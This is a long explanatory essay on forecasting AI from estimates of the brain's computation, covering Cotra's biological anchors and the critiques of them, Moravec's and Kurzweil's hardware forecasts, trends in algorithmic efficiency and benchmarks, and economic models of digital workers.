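Counting only from birth may leave out most of the brain's training, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's wiring. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in 2019, noting that foals walk within hours of birth and spiders hunt without lessons. He concluded that most animal behaviour depends on wiring set by the genome. On this view, training an artificial network has to achieve what evolution and learning together achieve in animals, which would help explain why it takes more data than a childhood provides.

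Zador also pointed out how little information the genome can hold. It contains about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 780 megabytes, which must cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. At 37 bits for each synapse's target, a complete wiring list for 10^14 synapses would take about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even one bit per synapse would take 16,000 times its capacity.

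So evolution can't have stored the strengths of most synapses one by one, but it could have stored rules, such as which types of cell connect to which. A short rule can produce an enormous network, as CerebroSim's formula does. Zador thought this limit was useful because it left room only for fairly general rules. But detailed knowledge that differs from person to person, such as a language or the layout of a town, has to come from experience.

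Evolution may also have determined what the brain tries to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He divides the brain into a part that learns during an animal's life and a part that steers the learning. The article's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which are measures of error that a learning system tries to reduce. AI developers play a similar role when they choose a network's design and decide what to reward. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 leave out the years of research behind those choices, just as a lifetime total leaves out evolution.

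### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned comparisons like these into a forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), using Carlsmith's estimates for the brain. She warned at the time that many of the numbers were still changing and asked readers not to circulate the main graphs on their own.

The forecast is about "transformative" AI. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of the 200-page draft, defines this as a model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when a developer would be able to afford that much computation.

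Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used six "anchors", each a different guess at how much computation it takes to produce something like a human mind. The simplest, the lifetime anchor, starts from 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because machines people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also ruled out the lowest values, which brought the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

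Three of the other anchors are based on artificial neural networks. They use the brain's FLOP/s to set the size of the model, and evidence from machine learning to estimate how long it would have to train. Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much arithmetic in each "subjective second" as a brain does in a second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, which for a language model means three or four words. She then gave the model as many parameters as current networks that do that much arithmetic per subjective second, and estimated the number of training examples from the number of parameters.

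The last factor is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but if the model is learning to run a company, a good decision may look bad for months. With the same number of examples, a task that takes an hour to judge needs 3,600 times as much computation as one that takes a second. Cotra didn't know which horizon would be necessary, so she made separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons, ranging from one subjective second to 10^9 subjective seconds, or about 30 years.

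The genome anchor assumes the model computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, instead of using the human brain. It assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

| Anchor | Use of the human brain's FLOP/s | Median training FLOP | Weight |
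|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Multiplied by 30 years and by about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Sets the model's speed and size | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Sets the model's speed and size | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Sets the model's speed and size | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | Sets the model's speed only | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | None | 10^41 | 10% |

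The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The evolution figure is easy to check roughly. Neurons have existed for somewhere between 600 million and a billion years, so 10^41 FLOP works out at 3,000 to 5,000 FLOP/s per worm, or 10 to 17 for each of its 302 neurons. That is low but not absurd. (Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has reviewed the model twice, gives the total as 10^45.)

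An error in the brain estimate affects some anchors more than others. In the lifetime and genome anchors, training compute is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate produces a tenfold error in the total. The neural-network anchors are more sensitive, because a faster brain implies a larger model, and a larger model needs more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so the training total grows as the brain's FLOP/s to the power 1.8. A tenfold error in the brain estimate then changes the total by a factor of 63, and the full width of Carlsmith's range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, changes it by a factor of about 16 million. Cotra considered the horizon length, which covers a factor of a billion, the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

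### The dates

Cotra extrapolated three trends to estimate when developers could afford these totals. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

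The combined model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The lifetime anchor had little influence on these dates because she gave it only 5% of the weight. One reason was that if a lifetime's worth of computing were enough, someone should have been able to build transformative AI already, and nobody had. In 2019, 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million, and DeepMind had used about 10^23 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Even with the factor of 1,000, the anchor implied it was fairly likely that a project not much larger than AlphaStar would have been enough.

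### Can a brain put a date on anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in 2021. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. He thought the brain was almost no help in estimating the third, because it shows how much computing evolution needed, and evolution's methods are nothing like an engineer's.

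Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that a forecast based on computation looks more sensible only because nobody knows the details of how they differ.

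He also expected most of the errors to be overestimates. As researchers learn more, the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less computation, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 should be too high, as he thought estimates based on rerunning evolution obviously were. More careful probabilities wouldn't help if they were centred on the wrong quantity.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would take it. If someone found a cheaper route first, transformative AI would arrive earlier, so her dates were a soft upper limit. This answers much of Yudkowsky's complaint, since an upper limit doesn't require machines to use computation the way brains do.

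Karnofsky would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions than power consumption did.

But an upper limit is valid only if the compute-intensive route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large they became. So far, he has been wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, found that models had kept improving fairly predictably with more computing and that no new approach had replaced them.

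Yudkowsky was more accurate about the direction of the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts for human-level AI now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A soft upper limit can be correct even if AI arrives decades earlier, which makes it a poor guide to the date. Cotra had been less willing than Karnofsky to call her dates a limit. She treated them as a rough central estimate, because missing data, safety testing or regulation could delay AI even after the computing became affordable.

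### The case for a single lifetime

*Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that Cotra dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. The argument assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike those in current neural networks, that people could understand it, and that someone will eventually work it out. On these assumptions, the fact that 10^24 FLOP is already affordable does not count against the anchor, because nobody can run the algorithm until it is discovered. The data requirements of current networks would not apply either, since an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as much experience as a brain does.

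He also objected to the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into the FLOP that a digital computer would need, so in Byrnes's view a further allowance for the inferiority of human engineering counts the same thing twice. He compared it with energy use. On the supercomputers he had in mind, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000 on the grounds that human inventions are less efficient than nature. (The chips in Colossus 2 would need less than one kilowatt at their peak speed, but the logic is the same.)

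Byrnes himself guessed that the factor should be well below one. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm. A faithful simulation has to track every cell and connection, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with a sine function in one line of code. The purpose of most of the brain's circuits is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the 10^15 FLOP/s such shortcuts would save.

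The double-counting objection also depends on his assumptions. Cotra's factor was partly an allowance for machines that learn less from each example than people do, and Llama 3 was trained on 120,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. An allowance seems reasonable for such models, and would be unnecessary only if researchers found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain.

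Byrnes gave at least a 25% chance that, once they did, developers would need less than ten years to turn it into a mature system and less than $10 million to train it. Time is one obstacle, because if the system had to live through 30 years of experience in order, even a fast computer might take years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days, and at the same speed 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, but AlphaStar learned from many games at once. Nobody knows whether ten copies of a brain-like system could each spend an hour on something different and then merge what they had learned. Animals can't do this, but a reader pointed out that they have no way of copying themselves, so they provide no evidence either way. Byrnes agreed that his worst case was probably too pessimistic.

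His ten years start when the algorithm is discovered, so the argument gives no date for transformative AI. It does show that a low estimate of the computing required could be right even though existing projects have failed to achieve transformative AI, as long as what they lack is knowledge.

### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

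The main change was in what she thought the first transformative model would have to do. She had imagined a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year.

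This lower requirement also made the shorter horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to master unfamiliar skills quickly, and thought it could acquire this ability only by practising on many long learning tasks. A model that writes code and tests small changes to other models might not need that ability. Models had also improved faster on several benchmarks than forecasters expected.

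Another change pushed Cotra's dates later. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase training data in direct proportion to a model's size, which is faster than Cotra had assumed. Because she had fixed her model at the size of a brain, it now needed more data and more computing. A reader found this strange, because the team had discovered how to train better models for the same money, and that ought to bring AI closer. The reader was right if a smaller model with more data can do the job, since the later date follows only if the model has to be as large as a brain.

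Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review traced most of the remaining error to the forecast of affordability. Cotra's assumptions implied that the effective computing available for training, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she had expected. Putting the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model moves its date from 2043 to 2030. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that Cotra's revision had listed about five reasons for earlier dates, and none was simply faster progress in algorithms.

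The review also found that the choice of anchors mattered little. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as using all six.

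## Has brain-level hardware predicted what machines can do?

Before Cotra, forecasters usually asked the simpler question of when an affordable computer would be as fast as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted dates in or near the 2020s. AI has become far more capable in this decade, so their timing was roughly right. But the fastest supercomputers had passed all of their estimates of the brain's computing power years earlier without a similar advance in AI, and recent models show that ability depends heavily on things other than computing power.

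### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

When Moravec began working on robot vision in the early 1970s, AI researchers' computers did about a million operations a second. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought this was enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain did 10^12 operations a second, a million times as many as the machines he was using.

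In 1974 Hans Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap between computers and the human brain in about ten years, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded such a project, and his later forecasts assumed that human equivalence would have to wait until the hardware became cheap.

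| Forecast | Brain figure, operations a second | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
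| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

Moravec based his last two brain figures on his retina calculation. He scaled it up by number of neurons in 1988 and by volume instead in 1998, a change that made the figure ten times larger. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster computers, so he expected human-like machines soon after brain-level hardware.

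Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and intelligence. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in about twenty years. His 2005 book put all living human brains together at 10^26, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which is 10^16 each for ten billion people. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* has $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations a second in 2020. The 2005 book dated human-level intelligence to 2029, according to Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity is Nearer*.

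In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

### What $1,000 buys

An Nvidia H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and costs about $40,000, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from Epoch AI. At that price, $10,000 buys 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 25 times what Moravec's 1988 forecast required.

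His 1998 forecast was close too. At the H100's price, $1,000 buys a quarter of the 10^14 he wanted, but gaming hardware is cheaper. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a graphics card, at $1,599 in 2022 and rates it at about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or almost exactly 10^14 per $1,000. (The card also needs a computer to run in.)

Kurzweil was much too optimistic. In 2022, two years after his date, the same card gave about a hundredth of the 10^16 calculations per second he had predicted for the price. He also expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 by the early 2030s, a thousand times what the card offers. According to Shiller, performance per dollar has lately risen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years, until about 2048. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticises him for choosing examples of exponential growth and ignoring technologies that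 had not grown that way. Computing performance per dollar did grow exponentially, but its growth slowed.

### When supercomputers passed the brain

The TOP500 lists show when the fastest machine first exceeded each brain estimate on the Linpack test.

| Speed passed, FLOP/s | Year and machine | Brain estimate of that size | What AI could do that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1997, ASCI Red | Moravec, 1970s | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion |
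| 10^13 | 2002, Earth Simulator | Moravec, 1988 | A chess program on a small server drew a match with the next champion |
| 10^14 | 2005, BlueGene/L | Moravec, 1998 | Driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10^15 | 2008, Roadrunner | Carlsmith's central figure | A program beat a professional at Go with a nine-stone head start |
| 10^16 | 2011, K computer | Kurzweil, 2005 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
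| 10^17 | 2018, Summit | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | A language model matched people at finding answers in a short passage |
| 10^18 | 2022, Frontier | The popular exaflop | ChatGPT held conversations and wrote simple programs |

None of these AI systems ran on the supercomputer in its row. The machines that could match a brain on paper were used for physics and weather, while AI advanced on other hardware. The table therefore shows only that the existence of such machines made no visible difference to AI. It doesn't show that their computing power would have been useless to AI researchers.

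Moravec predicted in 1998 that the supercomputers of ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, but that their owners would need them for scientific problems. In 2008 Roadrunner had ten times the speed he thought necessary, and nobody used it to build an artificial person. Even his forecast from the late 1970s was accurate about hardware. He said that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a 10^12 machine in about 20 years, and ASCI Red, at one of those laboratories, reached that speed in 1997.

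### What the forecasts got right

Moravec also foresaw how developers would make AI software. He had noticed that when ordinary computers ran at ten million instructions a second, engineers designed the parts of text-reading programs by hand. At a hundred million, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He expected learning to matter more as computers got faster. He also expected developers to train programs on big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that ran them, and then copy the results. The ratio is now larger. Colossus 2 has enough chips to run about 160,000 copies of Mistral Large 4.

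But he did not work out the economic consequences of this idea. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful, and concluded that AI would have to wait until brain-level hardware cost $1,000. But if developers can copy a trained program millions of times, it can be worth spending far more than $20 million to train it. The breakthroughs of the 2020s came from companies that did so, whereas he had expected them to come from cheap hardware.

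He was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. By his conversion, a robot with 10^8 operations a second had the mental power of a housefly, and one with 10^9 had that of a guppy. This scale implied that machines would see and move like animals before they reasoned like people. Instead, language models write software while robots remain limited. Shiller expects robots to stay a niche product for most of the next ten years.

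Kurzweil said that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", which many retellings of his forecast leave out. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with hardware progress in years, so his argument gave no reason to expect the software and hardware to arrive at the same time. He forecast that computers would simulate a whole brain by 2025. In 2026, CerebroSim simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but with largely random wiring. Brain scans have contributed little to today's capable AI models.

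Kurzweil's 2029 date for a machine passing the Turing test, in which it tries to convince a judge that it is human, may still prove right. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

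The good timing is only weak evidence that the brain figures were right, because the dates hardly depended on them. Moravec thought computers were doubling in performance every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, a hundredfold error in the brain figure moves the date by less than seven years. This is how Kurzweil could use a figure 200 times Moravec's and still give a similar date. If performance grew by 30% a year instead, a hundredfold error would move the date by almost 18 years.

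The lifetime total fits the timing of AI progress better, but its range is so wide that the fit is weak evidence for the method. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, and the largest language models passed that amount of training in about 2021 or 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. But estimates of the lifetime total range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Developers passed the lower number before 2020 and the upper one around 2025, so a breakthrough at any time in between would have looked like a success for the method.

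### Less training, better model

A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that computing power alone does not determine ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor, yet it was clearly better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, it reported 38% and 75%. Answers to public tests can leak into training data, so it is more certain that GPT-5 is better than by how much.

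GPT-5's lead came from how OpenAI used its computing power. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they reward it for good answers and can teach it to reason step by step. OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more effort into post-training. GPT-5 scored 53% on the software test with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a large part of its lead came from the extra computing it did while working on each problem.

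Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern of using about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the previous version, it would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Many people took its smaller size and modest reception as a sign that progress had stalled. *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* disputes this and argues that GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best available models of their kind at release.

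Chinese open models provide a more extreme comparison. *How to update if pre training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about three lifetimes of brain activity, compared with several hundred for GPT-4.5. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1-0528 scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, ten points above GPT-4.5.

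### One model, two scores

The same model can perform very differently depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, with different software around the model.

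The difference was in the harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score, 62.7%, came from the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the foundation treats that score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model's training was the same in both runs, so training compute cannot explain why it failed more than a third of the test in one and almost none of it in the other. The second harness may have led the model to do more computing per puzzle, or just to use its memory better.

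### How fast do algorithms improve?

The computing needed for a given ability also falls over time as researchers find better methods. *GATE* uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for both language models and computer vision, so the same result takes 2.5 times less computing each year. Other estimates range from about 3 times less to about 60 times less.

The estimates differ this much partly because they measure different things. An estimate can measure the drop in computing needed either to predict text equally well or to reach the same score on a set of tests. Estimates based on test scores tend to show faster progress because they include gains from post-training and from learning from the output of stronger models.

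GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a model of equal ability would need about 7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, a little less than one lifetime of brain activity. If it fell sixtyfold a year, the model would need 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under three days at 40% of its peak speed. That seems far too little for a model trained from scratch, so the highest rates probably either don't last for several years or depend on having a better model to learn from. The Chinese models came a little over two years after GPT-4 and were more capable, but used nearly seven times less pretraining compute, which suggests that the lowest rates are too low.

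These gains make it hard to use any estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will match its abilities. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about four years of progress make up for a hundredfold error in the estimate. At sixtyfold a year, it takes just over one year.

### The case that compute matters

Computing power still matters a great deal, though other things matter too. Its effect is hard to measure because algorithms and data usually improve as spending rises. Meta's Llama 3 models come close to a controlled experiment, because the company released eight text-only versions in eight months and its methods can't have changed much in that time. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tmychow found in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that their test scores rose with pretraining compute.

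He then used this relationship to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from having ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted, so it disappointed only because developers had found cheaper ways to get a larger improvement.

Some of those more efficient methods also use more computing, but at a different stage. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that models released years apart can be ranked together. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason step by step. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and its o3 scored 147.1 seven months later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, at about the time companies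 began to put more into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so the faster improvement came with more computing per question.

History also supports Moravec against McCarthy. Computers with 10^6 operations a second could follow a white line on a mottled background, and Moravec estimated that finding objects in clutter took 10^10. Running Mistral Large 4 takes 10^13. In fifty years of trying, nobody has found an equally capable program that would run on the computers of 1974, though one may be possible. Some of the progress in algorithms also depends on hardware, because faster computers let researchers test more ideas.

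More computing improves models gradually, and the evidence doesn't support a threshold at the level of the brain. Performance depends on both the total computing used in training and the amount used per answer, and a machine's FLOP/s alone measures neither.

### Sixteen hours of work on less than a brain

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, though it warned that its test tasks are too short for reliable measurements above that. The figure for the earlier GPT-4 was about three and a half minutes.

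Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, but it quite possibly runs on less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. To reach that figure at 100 tokens a second, the model would need five trillion active parameters, far more than any of the open models discussed earlier. Over 16 hours, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would have to process nearly 600 million tokens to match that total.

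One explanation is that the brain uses far more computing than these tasks need. In chess, for example, Deep Blue matched the speed of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec suggested that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat, was using his brain at about one-thirtieth efficiency for chess, and took this as support for his estimate. But in 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a phone that ran less than about 10^9 instructions a second. By the same reasoning, a grandmaster's efficiency would be less than one in 100,000. The chess comparison therefore showed how good chess programs were in 1997, but very little about the brain.

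Most of the brain may also be busy with things other than the task at hand. A programmer writing code is also seeing, sitting upright, breathing and hearing traffic. Shiller notes that the cerebellum has a large share of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to thinking, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can live normally. He guesses that the parts needed for a mind account for 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The lower figure is the same as for Mistral Large 4. A person doing explicit calculations achieves even less, under one instruction a second by Moravec's estimate.

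The remaining possibility is that the models can't do everything the programmer can, but the tests don't show this. There is good evidence for it. METR's headline figure is the length of task a model completes half the time, and the tasks it can do reliably are much shorter. In METR's 2025 evaluation, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only about 25 minutes at 80%. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained and easy to score, unlike much of an employee's work. Astra failed over a third of ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, although the puzzles need no specialist knowledge. A person who spends 16 hours on a program also remembers the lessons next month, whereas doing the work doesn't change a model's parameters.

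But adding a missing ability does not necessarily require more FLOP/s. On ARC-AGI-3, better context management alone raised the same model's score to almost 100%. Learning permanently from experience might require more, because the parameters would have to change, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model. Even that would raise 10^13 FLOP/s only to about 3 × 10^13.

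The first explanation is probably the most important for tasks like METR's, because programming is too recent for brains to have evolved to do it efficiently. The gap between what the brain uses and what a machine needs could be much smaller for seeing, moving and learning from few examples, which brains have been evolving to do for much longer. The second explanation could account for a factor of 10 to 100 on its own. The third is certainly true to some extent, but nobody knows how to quantify it in FLOP/s.

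### Brain figures in current forecasts

*GATE* simulates how AI might automate the economy, and uses Carlsmith's estimate to set the computing that the hardest jobs need. It ranks tasks from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. For a task at position i, the basic cost of doing one person's work for a year is:

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP

The easiest task represents reading printed characters, at about a million FLOP each and 20 characters a second. The hardest takes 10^24 FLOP a year. Epoch AI reached that figure by converting Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, then raising it about thirtyfold because the brain is thought to be very efficient. Byrnes's objection to Cotra applies here too, since Carlsmith had already estimated what a digital computer would need. The yearly total also covers all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

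The model calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the available computing by the amount each worker needs. An H100 at full speed does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so one worker on the hardest tasks needs 32 of them, which cost about $1.3 million. Shiller similarly estimates how many digital minds the world's hardware could support. In his moderate scenario, all AI chips together reach 6.16 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If 1% of that ran digital minds and each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, there could be 6.16 million at once.

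The table shows how these results change if the brain figure is 100 times too high or too low. The third row uses the earlier estimate of 34 million H100-equivalents worldwide, all running at their 16-bit peak.

| Result | Brain needs 100 times less | Figure as used | Brain needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for one worker on *GATE*'s hardest tasks | 0.3 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Price of those chips | $13,000 | $1.3 million | $130 million |
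| Such workers on all of today's AI chips | 107 million | 1.07 million | 10,700 |
| Shiller's digital minds in 2030, with 1% of computing | 616 million | 6.16 million | 61,600 |
| Shiller's digital minds in 2050, with 1% of computing | 32.5 billion | 325 million | 3.25 million |

For *GATE*, the error determines whether automating the hardest jobs is affordable. Chips for $13,000 would cost less than most employees earn in a year, but spending $130 million on chips to replace one employee would almost never be worthwhile. The error matters less for easier tasks. If the cost of the easiest task stays the same, a hundredfold change in the cost of the hardest task means a tenfold change in the middle of the range. *GATE* allows for this uncertainty by letting users vary the spread between the easiest and hardest tasks by a factor of 100 in either direction.

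*GATE* uses the brain estimate a second time in its figure for the training needed to automate everything, 10^36.5 FLOP, which comes from Cotra's report. In her neural-network anchors, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate changes the training total by a factor of about 4,000. Correcting only the compute needed to run AI would therefore miss what may be the larger effect. *GATE* also assumes that AI masters tasks in a single order from easy to hard, so it can't represent a model that does 16 hours of programming but fails at a puzzle most people can solve.

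Shiller's main estimates are safer from this error because they aren't based on the brain. He thinks a small language model, at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, is a more realistic guide, and he assumes that 0.01% of computing goes to digital minds, which gives 44 million of them in 2030. He considers shares from 0.001% to 10% possible. That is a 10,000-fold range, so the uncertainty about how people will use the chips is 100 times larger than a hundredfold error about the brain.

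The error could still overturn his conclusion that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. His separate estimate of demand has a median of 1.34 billion minds in 2050. If each were active for six hours a week, as he assumes for virtual friends, about 48 million would be running at any moment. If each mind needed 10^15 FLOP/s, 1% of the world's computing power in the moderate scenario could run 325 million, which is more than enough. At 10^17 FLOP/s each, it could run only 3.25 million, and most of the demand would go unmet unless people gave digital minds a much larger share.
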